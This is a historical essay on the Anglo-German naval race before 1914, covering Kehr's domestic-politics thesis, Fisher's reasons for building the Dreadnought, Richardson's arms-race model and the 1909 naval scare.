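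Profits were low in 1909, but some businessmen had expected to gain from naval work ten years earlier. In February 1900 Carl Laeisz, a shipowner who chaired the board of Blohm & Voss, openly welcomed the prospect of steady naval work that did not depend on the state of trade. He and others like him had a clear financial reason to want the second Navy Law. Most of the steel industry had much less at stake. Even in 1913, material for merchant ships and warships together made up only about 3 per cent of German iron production. Kehr's bargain could therefore have benefited Krupp and the shipyards, but hardly the makers of rails and girders.

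### Eley's objection and the replies

Geoff Eley argued in 1974 that Kehr had treated two separate projects as one. In Eley's account, *Sammlungspolitik* in 1897 and 1898 was a defensive alliance concerned with tariffs and opposition to the Social Democrats. Its organizers said little about the fleet because they knew that many landowners disliked it. Tirpitz and Bülow, by contrast, were trying to attract a broader and more liberal public that cared more about world trade and national greatness than the price of rye. The two projects shared some supporters but could easily conflict, as the canal dispute suggests.

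Eley's second objection was to the idea that the elites used nationalism to manipulate everyone else. He found that many active members of the Navy League were middle-class people who had entered politics on their own initiative. They thought the established parties were timid and attacked the government for the same reason. On this view, the campaigns against Tirpitz after 1904 were to be expected from a movement with its own aims.

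Historians closer to Kehr, such as Wehler, can reply that a government may pursue two projects together without joining them in one program. The same ministers needed the same parties for the fleet and the tariff, and they had to consider how one would affect the other. Some contemporaries also connected the fleet with the struggle against socialism. A week after the vote of March 1898, the Volksblatt quoted the pro-government *Schlesische Zeitung*, which hoped the Centre would not split over the fleet. It wrote that a divided Centre could not resist the Social Democrats, and that the parties that upheld the state had to fight democracy of every shade.

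This is good evidence that supporters of the existing order saw an advantage in the new majority. But the newspaper was commenting after the vote, and its main concern was the unity of the Catholic Centre Party, which is not part of Kehr's bargain between industry and landowners. Kehr did include the Centre in his wider account, but judging by the votes, it deserves a larger place there.

Officials and industrialists created the Navy League, as Kehr's defenders can also point out, so manipulation is a reasonable description of its first years. But manipulation does not explain why so many people joined after control from above had weakened, or why they asked for more ships than the manipulators wanted.

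### Permitting a fleet and causing one

A party that could block a policy and does not has permitted it, but it has caused the policy only if its own wishes were part of the reason anyone first pursued it. The Centre permitted the fleet in 1898 and 1900. It had not asked for battleships, and a third of its deputies voted against them. The Conservatives also permitted the fleet, whether or not they were promised something on grain. The National Liberals and the shipbuilders came closer to causing it, because they wanted a fleet and campaigned for it, but they did not draw up the program and could not speed it up.

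Tirpitz still needed a majority in the Reichstag, which helps to explain why he started with a modest request in 1898 and why the law limited the taxes that could pay for the fleet. The need for a majority also made the fleet vulnerable later, when the parties that had voted for the ships quarrelled over who should pay for them.

The votes are not evidence for or against Berghahn's version of the domestic reading, since Tirpitz could have planned to weaken the Reichstag even while the Centre believed it was restraining the navy. Mollin doubts that Germany's authoritarian system was essential. He thinks an advanced industrial Germany without it would also have acquired a battle fleet, though perhaps with less emotion. Nobody can test that directly, but it is believable because the American navy made similar demands.

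Better evidence that the coalition caused the fleet would be a case in which industrialists, landowners or party leaders made the navy office ask for ships it had not wanted. In 1900 the Reichstag instead reduced the navy office's request, cutting six large cruisers for overseas service from the bill and keeping all 38 battleships.

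## Why Britain built the Dreadnought and what it changed

In the spring of 1905 British yards began two battleships of the *Lord Nelson* class, each with four 12-inch guns and ten 9.2-inch guns. That October Portsmouth dockyard began HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns and otherwise only light weapons for use against torpedo boats. Its main advantages were better aim at long range and greater speed than any other battleship.

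### Guns of one size

Gunners at that time found the range largely by trial and error. They fired, an observer high on the mast watched the splashes, and if the shells fell short the gunners raised their aim. Shells of different sizes follow different curves and take different times to arrive, so each size of gun needs its own correction. But at several miles an observer could hardly tell the splash of a 12-inch shell from that of a 9.2-inch one, so he did not know which guns to correct. This is why, according to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, smaller guns could make it harder to hit with the larger ones. If all the guns were alike, the crew could fire several together, see where the shells landed, and apply the same correction to every gun.

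Navies wanted to fight at longer range partly because torpedo range was increasing. But Fisher had earlier preferred medium guns to the heaviest ones, Ross writes in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, because they fired much faster and could cover an enemy ship with hits. He changed his mind once his advisers thought that heavy guns could also fire quickly and accurately. Ross suspects that saving money by stocking only one type of heavy gun and ammunition mattered at least as much to him as performance in battle.

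The *Dreadnought* was also the first large warship with turbine engines. In older ships, steam pushed pistons up and down, and the engines shook badly and tended to break down when run at full power for long. In a turbine, steam spins a bladed wheel, so a ship can keep up a high speed for many hours. A fleet that is three knots faster than its enemy can usually choose the range and decide whether to fight.

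| | *Lord Nelson* | *Dreadnought* | *Invincible* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Older battleship | First dreadnought | First battle cruiser |
| Heavy guns | Four 12-inch, ten 9.2-inch | Ten 12-inch | Eight 12-inch |
| Engines | Pistons | Turbines | Turbines |
| Designed speed | 18 knots | 21 knots | 25 knots |
| Thickest side armour | 12 inches | 11 inches | 6 inches |
| Displacement | About 16,000 tons | 17,900 tons | About 17,300 tons |
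| Approximate cost | £1.5 million | £1.68 million | £1.7 million |
| Time from keel to completion | Over three years | 14 months | About three years |

On these figures the *Dreadnought* cost only 12 per cent more than a *Lord Nelson*, but the Admiralty's number is probably too low. Sir William White, who had designed many of Britain's earlier battleships, pointed out that the dockyard could not have built the ship so fast without parts paid for in earlier budgets. White disliked Fisher, but he was right that the speed was exceptional, since a large warship normally took at least two years to build. The *Dreadnought* received gun turrets intended for the *Lord Nelsons*, which is one reason those ships took so long.

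### The ship Fisher wanted more

Britain's naval program for 1905–06 contained one battleship and four armoured cruisers, though the government later dropped one of the cruisers. Armoured cruisers were large, fast ships that could operate far from home. France had been building them since 1890 to attack British merchant shipping. The three that Britain ordered in 1905 became the *Invincible* class, the first battle cruisers. They were fast enough to catch any armoured cruiser and had guns big enough to destroy it.

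A battle cruiser had only about half the *Dreadnought*'s armour, so it had to hit the enemy from too far away for the enemy to reliably hit back. Fisher was counting on a device that the inventor Arthur Pollen was developing to calculate the movements of a distant target. If no such device worked, the battle cruiser would be a very expensive ship that could not safely fight a battleship.

In May 1904 Fisher wrote that torpedoes and submarines had made existing battleships useless. Lord Selborne, then First Lord, noted in the margin that the Japanese, who were winning a naval war with battleships, did not seem to agree. Yet in the same paper Fisher listed a 21-knot battleship among the four types of ship the navy should build, along with a 25-knot armoured cruiser, a destroyer and a submarine.

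Ross argues that Fisher treated the *Dreadnought* as a stepping stone, which would explain why he hurried to finish a ship he meant to replace. Fisher doubted that politicians and admirals would give up battleships at once, and a successful battleship could convince them that turbines and a single size of gun worked. He could also speed up the work at Portsmouth, a naval dockyard he had once run, whereas a private firm, Armstrong Whitworth, had helped design the *Invincible*. Ross infers this from the circumstances, since Fisher seldom gave his reasons and boasted that he never explained anything.

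If that was the plan, it failed. The *Dreadnought* was famous two years before the first battle cruiser was ready for trials, so the Admiralty had to place its next orders without knowing how well the battle cruisers would perform. In January 1906 a committee of officers Fisher had picked himself recommended that all the large ships in the next program be dreadnoughts. With most of the Russian fleet gone, the committee saw little remaining need for cruisers to hunt raiders on distant oceans, and Germany, the only likely enemy left, was building battleships.

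### The case that Fisher was not thinking about Germany

Arthur Marder, whose books dominated the subject from the 1940s to the 1970s, believed that Fisher built the *Dreadnought* and reformed the navy mainly to meet the German threat. Later historians, whom their opponents call revisionists, disagree. Jon Sumida began this criticism with a study of naval finance. Britain was short of money after the Boer War of 1899–1902, and armoured cruisers had grown as large and expensive as battleships. According to the blog Naval Gazing (2018), Britain thought it needed twice as many armoured cruisers as its main rivals, France and Russia. Selborne told his admirals to stop asking how to pay for an ideal plan and to ask how much fighting power they could get for each pound.

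According to Nicholas Lambert, Fisher meant to do this by replacing the battleships that the navy kept at home to prevent an invasion, the small cruisers in the colonies and the armoured cruisers on the trade routes. Submarines and torpedo boats would make the seas around Britain too dangerous for an invading fleet, which Lambert calls flotilla defence, and squadrons of battle cruisers would sail from Britain to wherever the empire needed them. NOSI's *Geography, Technology, and British Naval Strategy in the Dreadnought Era* (2006) summarizes Sumida's view that Mahan wanted to concentrate the fleet at the centre, whereas Fisher thought the empire could be defended at its edges.

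In the revisionist account, Germany was a secondary concern. It had few armoured cruisers, and British submarines and torpedo boats could deal with its battle fleet if it came near the British coast. Fisher's own attacks on the battleship support this account, as does the 1905 program. A government chiefly worried about German battleships would hardly have ordered three or four cruisers for every battleship.

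In *Righting the Scholarship* (2015), Lambert links the battle cruiser to a change in the two-power standard and to the money for the old-age pensions that Parliament approved in 1908. Governments changed the official name of the *Invincibles* from armoured cruisers in 1905 to armoured vessels in 1906, battleship cruisers in 1908 and battle cruisers in 1911. The name mattered because ministers measured British strength by counting battleships. If they could include the *Invincibles*, Britain would appear to need fewer new battleships.

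### The case that he was

Seligmann replies that the Admiralty was not very afraid of France and Russia. In *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906*, he draws on British naval attachés' reports of slow Russian shipyards, corruption, and a Black Sea fleet laid up for eight months of every year. By September 1900 the director of naval intelligence had concluded that the Russian navy could not survive a long war at sea. The French had better sailors, but each new navy minister tended to undo his predecessor's plans. In 1901 Selborne wrote that Britain "ought certainly to defeat France and Russia".

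Fisher had sounded much more alarmed when he commanded the Mediterranean fleet from 1899 to 1902. Seligmann attributes this to Fisher's job, since a commander who wants more ships has good reason to exaggerate the danger on his station. Fisher's superiors complained at the time that he was exaggerating. Once he ran the whole navy, he rejected similar requests from others.

By 1904–05, when Fisher's advisers were designing the new ships, the navy had become so confident that Lord Charles Beresford, commanding the Channel Fleet, proposed out of chivalry to fight a Russian squadron with only half his battleships. The new director of naval intelligence worried that taxpayers "would probably enquire why they were paying for the other half", but the Admiralty did not doubt that Beresford would win.

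This evidence seriously weakens the idea that Fisher feared defeat by France and Russia, but it weakens the argument about cost less. In 1903 the Admiralty told a royal commission that it could contain attacks on trade because Britain had, or was building, more armoured cruisers than its opponents. The Admiralty's confidence therefore depended on continuing to build very expensive ships, and Fisher could have wanted a cheaper way to keep Britain safe even if he did not fear defeat.

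Fisher told a journalist in November 1901 that the Germans were Britain's "natural enemies everywhere" and that Britain should unite with France and Russia. In January 1906 the Admiralty argued for a formal alliance with France so that Britain would have only the German fleet to match. That September Fisher called Germany the "only possible foe for years to come". The last two statements are the clearest, but both came after work on the *Dreadnought* had begun and Russia had lost its fleet, so they cannot show what Fisher had in mind when he chose the design in early 1905.

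Britain may also have built the battle cruiser to counter Germany. Seligmann (2016), in *Germany's Ocean Greyhounds and the Royal Navy's First Battle Cruisers*, argues that the Admiralty feared Germany would arm its fast passenger liners and send them against British trade. If so, a ship designed to protect distant sea routes was not necessarily aimed at France and Russia. Lambert disputes this, and the surviving papers are hard to use. A review of Seligmann's book *The Royal Navy and the German Threat 1901–1914* notes that the records on trade protection are scattered and that the Admiralty threw many away.

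### What the war plans show

Flotilla defence is the weakest part of the revisionist case, because the Admiralty's war plans relied on battleships. The 1909 plans would have sent destroyers to watch the German coast and warn if the German fleet came out. Britain's 22 best battleships, based in Scotland, would have moved south to fight, while the next best 25 guarded the waters between the Channel and the Wash, a bay on the east coast. In late 1906 Fisher had also begun forming a new Home Fleet, with its newest battleships stationed at the mouth of the Thames.

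Lambert dismisses the similar plans of 1907 as a smokescreen to answer Beresford, who accused the Admiralty of having no plan for war with Germany. He also argues that no real plan was written down until 1912. Seligmann, in *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, objects that this makes the theory almost impossible to refute, because only documents that agree with it count as genuine and the rest count as propaganda. The plans of 1909 are especially hard to dismiss as propaganda, because the Admiralty sent typed copies only to the half a dozen admirals who would have carried them out.

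The revisionists are right that Fisher sometimes misled people and that many records are missing. Seligmann himself estimates that only about 2 per cent of the Admiralty's registered files survive. But the registers still list what the lost files contained, so a historian who thinks someone destroyed a particular plan can look for its title in them.

Other critics have reached similar conclusions. Morgan-Owen, in *A Revolution in Naval Affairs?*, finds more continuity than revolution in British policy and thinks historians have made too much of new technology. Christopher Bell finds that Churchill, as First Lord, adopted neither flotilla defence nor the battle cruiser as a substitute for the battleship, although the revisionists believe that Fisher's ideas were close to success in those years. Seligmann notes that by August 1914 Britain had ordered 32 dreadnought battleships, and that all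 those in service were in the North Sea facing Germany.

The evidence for the revisionist view is strongest for 1904 and early 1905, when Fisher needed savings and asked mostly for cruisers. Seligmann and Bell are on firmest ground after 1906, when Britain was clearly building and deploying ships against Germany. The *Dreadnought* belongs to the earlier period. Fisher saw Germany as one possible enemy, but the ship's design would probably have been much the same if Germany had never passed a Navy Law. Japan and the United States, which were not in a naval race with Germany, were planning battleships with many more heavy guns at the same time.

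Britain's reasons for building the Dreadnought made little difference to Tirpitz, because he could not send older battleships against dreadnoughts. A state can therefore start a new round of an arms race with a weapon it developed for other reasons, which complicates the strategic reading.

### Did the ship wipe out Britain's lead?

Critics complained at the time that Fisher had thrown away Britain's advantage in battleships, and historians still repeat the charge. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, writes that the *Dreadnought* made all earlier designs obsolete and so eliminated Britain's lead. If only dreadnoughts counted, Britain's dozens of older battleships were worth nothing and Germany could start almost level.

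| | Britain | Germany | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships of all ages, about 1898 | 54 | 14 | 3.9 |
| Modern battleships of the older type, end of 1908 | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service, October 1909 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service, August 1914 | 29 | 17 | 1.7 |

The first row repeats Hurd's figures. The second leaves out British ships older than the *Majestics* of the mid-1890s but includes the four oldest German battleships with modern armament, so it slightly understates Britain's lead. Adding the British ships of the early 1890s would raise the ratio to a little over two to one. 1914-1918-online gives the British total for 1914 and notes that Britain never lost its lead.

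Most of the decline in Britain's lead came before the *Dreadnought* could have had any effect. Germany had been adding battleships under the laws of 1898 and 1900 while Britain's oldest ships went out of use. By 1914 Britain's advantage in dreadnoughts was about the same as its advantage in modern battleships of the older type. The ships that the *Dreadnought* made obsolete in 1906 were already losing value with age, and Britain kept the shipyards, gun factories and trained crews it needed to build a new lead.

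The older battleships were still useful. In the 1909 war plans, the second of the two British fleets consisted of the next best battleships after the newest ones, mostly of the older type. In 1916 Germany took six of its older battleships to Jutland, the main fleet battle of the war. They were slow and vulnerable there, but a country with no dreadnoughts nearby would still have had to fear them.

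### The German pause

Germany began its last battleship of the older type in August 1905 and its first dreadnoughts in June 1907. During those 22 months it started no battleships, while Britain started four dreadnoughts and three battle cruisers. All seven were in service when the first German dreadnought, the *Nassau*, joined the fleet in October 1909. The *Nassau* carried twelve 11-inch guns but had piston engines and was slower than the *Dreadnought*.

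Fisher's secrecy delayed the Germans further, although White thought it pointless because foreign experts would find out what they needed anyway. Early reports led German designers to expect much smaller guns on the *Invincibles* than the ships actually carried. In response they built the *Blücher*, a large cruiser with 8.2-inch guns that was outclassed before it was finished. The first real German battle cruiser did not enter service until September 1910, more than two years after the first British one.

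Bigger ships also needed wider canals and larger harbours. The Kiel Canal, which opened in 1895, allowed the German fleet to move between the Baltic and the North Sea without sailing around Denmark. Its locks were 25 metres wide, so Germany's last pre-dreadnought battleships, at about 22 metres, could pass through, but the *Nassau*, at almost 27, could not. Work to widen the canal began in 1907 and finished only in June 1914. It cost more than 200 million marks, enough to pay for five ships like the *Nassau*, though the new battleships were not the only reason for the work, because merchant shipping had also outgrown the canal. The navy needed larger docks and harbour entrances at Wilhelmshaven as well. Britain had a similar problem on its east coast, where a new dockyard at Rosyth in Scotland was still unfinished when the war began, but its fleet did not depend on a single canal.

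The *Nassau* cost about 37 million marks, roughly 50 percent more than the German battleship before it, and this added to the strain on German public finance.

### Whether Britain should have waited

According to Ross, John Brooks thinks Fisher should not have moved first. The Admiralty had traditionally let other countries take the risk of a new design and then used its superior shipyards to overtake them. Brooks believes Britain could safely have built improved *Lord Nelsons* for a few more years, and that this would have delayed the next stage of the race. Germany was in no hurry, since its designers did not consider giving a ship more than four heavy guns until they heard about the *Dreadnought*.

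Ross answers that nobody would have learned anything from more *Lord Nelsons*, which would have looked slow and weak beside the *Invincibles*. Foreign plans are another reason to doubt that Britain could have waited long. Japan began the *Satsuma* in 1905 with a design for twelve 12-inch guns, and used smaller guns for most of them only because it ran short. The United States began the *South Carolina*, with eight 12-inch guns, in December 1906. By waiting, Britain might have gained two or three years in which Germany kept spending on ships that would soon be out of date. But it would have given up its head start, and could not be sure that Germany would be slow to copy the Americans.

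Fisher hoped that the speed of construction would make rival navies hesitate, and for about two years it did. The effect ended because Britain slowed down. It ordered three capital ships in each of the next two programs and then two, while Germany increased its rate to four a year. By early 1909 Britain had ordered 12 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers and Germany nine, with four more German ships due that year. Those four would put Germany ahead unless Britain ordered more, though they would have made little difference when older battleships still counted and Britain had a fleet of forty.

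The *Dreadnought* therefore delayed Germany at first and cost it a great deal of money. But it then made the race more intense, because the two navies were now compared by so few ships that a single year's orders could seem to decide which country would control the sea.

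## Did each side build in answer to the other?

Britain and Germany both ordered dreadnoughts every year from 1906 until the war. Both fleets would have grown whether the two countries were reacting to each other or each was building for its own reasons. The yearly building programs can help to tell these cases apart, once it is clear what a reaction would look like in the figures.

### Richardson's equation

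Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, put the action-reaction idea into mathematics. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, reviews what later researchers made of it. In a simplified yearly form, the equation for each country is:

change in own arms = (k × rival's arms) − (a × own arms) + g

The number k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival. The number a measures how much the cost of its existing fleet discourages it from building a larger one. The number g covers any standing motive that does not depend on the rival's present strength. The rival has a similar equation, with its own k, a and g. Both fleets grow faster and faster if the product of the two k's exceeds the product of the two a's, and eventually level off if it is smaller. Richardson said his equations described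 "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

The strategic reading, at least when it describes a spiral of fear, implies that k was large on both sides. The domestic reading emphasizes g, the wish for ships that a coalition at home would have had anyway, and a, the taxes that voters and landowners would accept. But g would also include a decision by Tirpitz to challenge Britain with sixty ships whatever the British did, so a large German g would not show that Kehr was right.

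Suppose Britain has 30 units of naval strength and Germany has 20. The table compares two sets of rules, with Richardson's g at zero in both. In the first, each country reacts to the other and is held back by the cost of its own fleet. In the second, each ignores the other (k is zero), and its fleet grows by a tenth every year because a bigger fleet supports more shipyards and a stronger lobby (a is negative).

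| | Each reacts to the other | Each follows pressures at home |
|---|---|---|
| British increase | 0.3 × German fleet − 0.1 × British fleet | 0.1 × British fleet |
| German increase | 0.1 × British fleet − 0.05 × German fleet | 0.1 × German fleet |
| Fleets after one year | 33 and 22 | 33 and 22 |
| Fleets after two years | 36.3 and 24.2 | 36.3 and 24.2 |
| First German increase if Britain had started with 40 | 3 | 2 |

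The two sets of rules produce identical fleets every year, so nobody could tell from the totals which set the countries were following. Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its accelerating growth as support. As Smith points out, purely internal pressures can produce the same growth. A common outside cause can also produce it. *Sea Power* (Koyama, Rahman and Sng, 2017) models two rival naval powers and finds that their spending converges as technology makes warships more powerful and more expensive.

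The last row of the table suggests a better test, which is to see whether a country changes its own program when its rival suddenly builds much more or much less than before. It should if it is reacting to the rival, but not if it is following pressures at home.

### What the statistical studies found

In *Nations in Conflict* (1975), the political scientists Nazli Choucri and Robert North fitted equations to data on six European great powers from 1870 to 1914. They tried to explain each country's military spending by its rivals' spending, its own previous budget, its overseas interests and the growth of its population and economy. In general, domestic growth and the previous budget explained more than the rivals' spending did. Choucri and North still thought that two countries arming mainly for domestic reasons would notice each other and might then begin to compete in earnest.

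This result gives Kehr less support than it seems. Population and income are domestic factors, but they are not bargains between parties. Levy (2017) complains in *Domestic Politics and War* that Choucri and North, like other theorists of war, generally leave out domestic politics. The influence of the previous budget is also ambiguous. A battleship took two or three years to build, so if a government ordered one because of its rival, most of the cost appeared in later budgets, where it would look like habit.

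In *Steaming in the Dark*, Stoll (1992) thinks earlier researchers often missed arms races between obvious rivals because they misunderstood how governments make decisions. He assumed that decision makers follow simple rules and look at how many weapons their rivals already have, and his model based on these assumptions very accurately reproduced the size of the British navy from 1860 to 1913. The two-power standard was such a rule. However, the size of a fleet is easier to model closely than a year's orders, because most of the ships were already there the year before.

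Across all periods, Smith finds limited evidence that any pair of countries has followed stable Richardson-type equations. India and Pakistan seemed to do so from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern then broke down. Britain's k may not have been constant, since the governing party changed in 1905 and the prime minister in 1908.

### The programs year by year

The table below counts dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by program year, which ran from April to March. The figures come from the ship lists in Sandhaus. They leave out Germany's last pre-dreadnoughts and the *Blücher*, which the British at first took for a battle cruiser.

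| Program year | Britain | Germany | Running totals | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | 4 and 0 | – |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | 7 and 2 | 3.5 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 10 and 5 | 2.0 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 12 and 9 | 1.3 |
| 1909–10 | 8, plus 2 from Australia and New Zealand | 4 | 22 and 13 | 1.7 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 27 and 17 | 1.6 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 32 and 21 | 1.5 |
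| 1912–13 | 5 | 2 | 37 and 23 | 1.6 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 42 and 26 | 1.6 |

Arthur Balfour's Unionist government (the Conservatives and their allies) approved the four British ships of 1905–06. As it left office in December 1905, its First Lord of the Admiralty, Lord Cawdor, recommended that Britain keep building four a year. The Liberals at first accepted this. Many of their candidates then promised to spend less on arms and more on social reform, and after winning a landslide in January 1906, the Liberals cut the next program to three.

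In December 1907 the Admiralty proposed only two ships for 1908–09, although the German government had published its bill for four a year weeks earlier. Fisher was comparing the total number of new ships on each side rather than matching German orders. Britain had nine built or under construction and Germany had four, and Sandhaus reports that the Admiralty did not think it could justify ordering more than two. Some ministers thought even two were too many. Fisher's junior colleagues on the Admiralty board were more worried than he was. According to Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, they pushed him into signing a memorandum that warned the cabinet against further cuts.

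A year later the British lead had shrunk to 12 ships against nine, and the government more than made up for its cuts. In April 1909 the Admiralty also gave up the two-power standard and aimed instead for 60 per cent more capital ships than Germany. From then on Britain ordered five ships a year whether Germany ordered four, two or three. Its yearly orders did not follow Germany's, but its lead in total ships stayed close to the target, slipping to about 50 per cent while Germany was building fast and recovering when Germany slowed down. This is what we would expect from Stoll's assumption about weapons stocks.

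### What the German amendments answered

From 1908, the German column follows the schedule in that year's law, except for the third ship of 1913–14, which came from the 1912 amendment. If Germany was reacting to British numbers, it must have done so when it changed the law.

The amendment of 1906 was partly a response to the *Dreadnought*. It allowed for larger battleships, and Bönker describes how the Germans fitted the new types into a program that stayed at three large ships a year. The amendment also added six cruisers, but these were an old request. Britain therefore changed the type of ships Germany built but had little effect on the number.

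The 1908 amendment is the hardest to explain as a reaction. When the German government published it in November 1907, Britain had cut its program from four ships to three and held it at three for a second year. Germany went from three to four, and its naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million in one year. If fear of British building drove the German program, British restraint should have made it easier to leave the law alone. On the view that the fleet was a deliberate challenge, a British pause was the best time to catch up, and Sandhaus thinks British complacency helped Tirpitz propose the increase. The wish for a permanent rate of three ships a year explains equally well why the amendment shortened the ships' service life.

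Tirpitz had never meant to accept the scheduled fall to two ships a year in 1912, so he already wanted another amendment before Britain ordered its eight ships. When he learned of the British program, he did not ask for more. In May 1909 he told Admiral Müller, the head of the emperor's naval cabinet, that the navy should "stick it out", and talked about better training and readiness.

The part of the 1912 amendment on crews was a more genuine response to Britain. War had seemed possible during a crisis over Morocco in 1911, and German commanders had seen how unready their fleet was. They wanted trained men more urgently than Tirpitz's extra battleships. Churchill had been preparing to reduce British naval spending, but dropped the plan when he saw the details of the German bill in February 1912. Germany then failed to find enough skilled sailors. While preparing the estimates for 1914–15,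 Churchill noted that three fewer German ships than expected would be in full commission, and he reduced the planned British increase to match. On readiness, then, each country did respond to the other, and Britain adjusted its plans down as well as up.

### The scare of 1909

Britain raised its building programme from two ships to eight after reports that Germany was secretly building ahead of its schedule. The Admiralty's officers in Berlin had already begun to doubt that British yards could still overtake any rival. In October 1906 the naval attaché, Commander Philip Dumas, reported that six German yards could each complete an 18,000-ton battleship within two years.

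Guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so the Admiralty also watched Krupp, whose works at Essen were growing by about five acres a year. In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, concluded that Germany would soon be able to begin eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's own maximum at six.

None of this showed that Germany intended to use its capacity. But in October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the navy had already ordered two battleships of the 1909 program, and Dumas's successor, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and senior manager at Vickers. In late February 1909 the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it. From there he saw the keel of a large battleship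 on a slip where the yard had until recently been building a cruiser.

The Admiralty had distrusted another informant, H. H. Mulliner of the Coventry Ordnance Works, because his firm would profit from a larger navy. Vickers would profit too, but Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval past. In this case the trust did little harm, since Heath had reported the early orders before Dawson went to Danzig.

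Until then the Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by the spring of 1912. If Germany gained a year on its schedule, it would have 17, and if it used all its capacity, it might have 21. Britain had 12 built or under construction. The cabinet argued over whether to add four, six or eight more, which would bring the total to 16, 18 or 20.

McKenna asked for six ships in December 1908. Asquith, the prime minister, had made him First Lord partly because McKenna was known for cutting budgets. Grey told the German ambassador that the program might be smaller if Germany slowed down. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, refused to go beyond four. Lloyd George dismissed the reports as "contractors' gossip" and warned Asquith that the cost would drive the radical Liberals into "open sedition".

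On 15 January the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty board, signed a statement that the German acceleration was real, and made it known that they would resign together if the cabinet ignored them. By February the Admiralty was asking for eight ships. On 24 February the cabinet settled for four at once and four more by April 1910 if German building made them necessary.

To establish the facts, Grey suggested on 10 March that each country let the other's naval attaché inspect its shipyards, but the Germans refused because Tirpitz wanted to keep his latest designs secret. In the Commons debate that began on 16 March, Asquith assumed that Germany would have 17 ships in the spring of 1912, and Balfour assumed 21. The next day Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that it would have 13, and not until late 1912. By then the Unionists had adopted the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait".

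At the end of March Tirpitz had to admit that he had promised two contracts early, but he insisted that the ships would not be finished early. The admission made the British less willing to believe his other assurances, and Fisher told one of the king's secretaries that "we must have a large margin against lying!"

In July the government asked for the second four of the eight ships, and Germany was no longer its only reason. Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning dreadnoughts, and Sandhaus notes that worry about the Mediterranean contributed to the decision.

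Tirpitz had told the truth about the delivery dates. The two ships were the battleship *Oldenburg*, at Schichau, and the battle cruiser *Goeben*, at Blohm & Voss. Schichau laid the *Oldenburg*'s keel in March 1909, a month before the program year began, but neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, because the navy kept changing its designs and the armour plate usually arrived late. British intelligence had seen the excellent factories but had largely missed these delays.

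By Seligmann's count, Germany had ten of the new ships in the spring of 1912, fewer than even the original forecast. By the completion dates in Sandhaus's lists, Britain had 15 at the end of that March. None of the second four, the extra ships that the public had demanded out of fear about that spring, was finished, and Britain did not need them then.

Nicholas Lambert has suggested that the Admiralty used public fears of Germany to get more money. Seligmann makes a convincing case that the Admiralty believed its own warnings in 1909. McKenna risked his career by reversing his position. One of the Sea Lords repeated the forecasts of 17 and 21 ships in a private letter to a fellow admiral, and the claim that Germany had placed the orders early still appeared in a confidential naval handbook in 1913. But officials can sincerely believe something that also suits their department. Seligmann finds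 that the Admiralty always chose the worst interpretation of the news from Germany, though he considers this prudent.

Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, thought that German statements and intentions mattered less than "what they can do when the need arises". By that reasoning, Britain was reacting to Krupp's workshops as much as to German battleships. An equation that counts only finished ships would therefore leave out part of what Britain was reacting to, and Germany could alarm Britain even while keeping to its published numbers.

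### Parties, newspapers and shipyards in Britain

Sandhaus argues that domestic considerations all but dominated the British response, and the timing of Britain's orders gives this view some support. Cawdor had advised ordering four ships a year, which would have made 20 in the five programs from 1905–06 to 1909–10. Britain did order 20, excluding the gifts from Australia and New Zealand, but in the sequence four, three, three, two and eight. The Liberals saved money by ordering fewer ships for three years, then made up the whole difference in 1909. Part of that year's increase therefore resulted from their own earlier cuts, and a steadier program might have caused less alarm in both countries.

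Newspapers and pressure groups had asked for large programs before the scare began. In February 1908 the conservative press wanted seven ships a year. The British Navy League called for eight after the *Daily Telegraph* published an interview that October in which Wilhelm II said most of his subjects disliked Britain. Rieser (2019), in *The German Naval Menace*, argues that the press in both countries made each nation misjudge the other and worked against politicians who wanted an understanding, although he accepts that Germany was a credible threat. The story that Germany was accelerating construction first appeared in a German newspaper, but British officers had heard rumours of it in the summer and checked it themselves. The British press therefore did not discover the danger, but its campaign made it harder for the cabinet to stop at four ships.

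Shipbuilders stood to gain from new orders. The Liberal cuts and a trade slump had left British yards short of work, and McKenna estimated that one dreadnought would employ about 7,000 men for two years. Fear of unemployment had also helped bring forward the order at the German yard Schichau that first alarmed the British. *The Economist* wrote in 1912 that an annual panic, with a bigger one every three or four years, had become an element of success in the armaments trade. A New Zealand newspaper reprinted the article as *The Naval Scare of 1909*.

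There is less evidence that the shipyards changed the result. At the election of January 1910 Portsmouth swung to the Unionists by nearly 20 per cent, but the other five towns that built dreadnoughts voted much like the rest of the country. In the Commons the larger program never came close to failing. An attempt to block the increase in March 1909 lost by 322 votes to 83, with only 36 Liberals joining Labour in voting to block it. Domestic politics explains a good deal about the timing of British orders and the fierce argument over who should pay, but much less about why most of both large parties agreed that Britain had to stay ahead.

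### A reaction mostly on one side

Britain's eight ships of 1909 are the closest case in this history to the test in the last row of the Richardson example. If Germany had been reacting to British numbers, it should have ordered more ships than it had planned, but it kept to its 1908 schedule. The earlier British cuts test the reaction in the other direction, and Germany increased its program after them. For the number of ships, the German k was close to zero. Tirpitz had designed the Navy Laws to protect his building rate from the Reichstag, and they also protected it from events in Britain.

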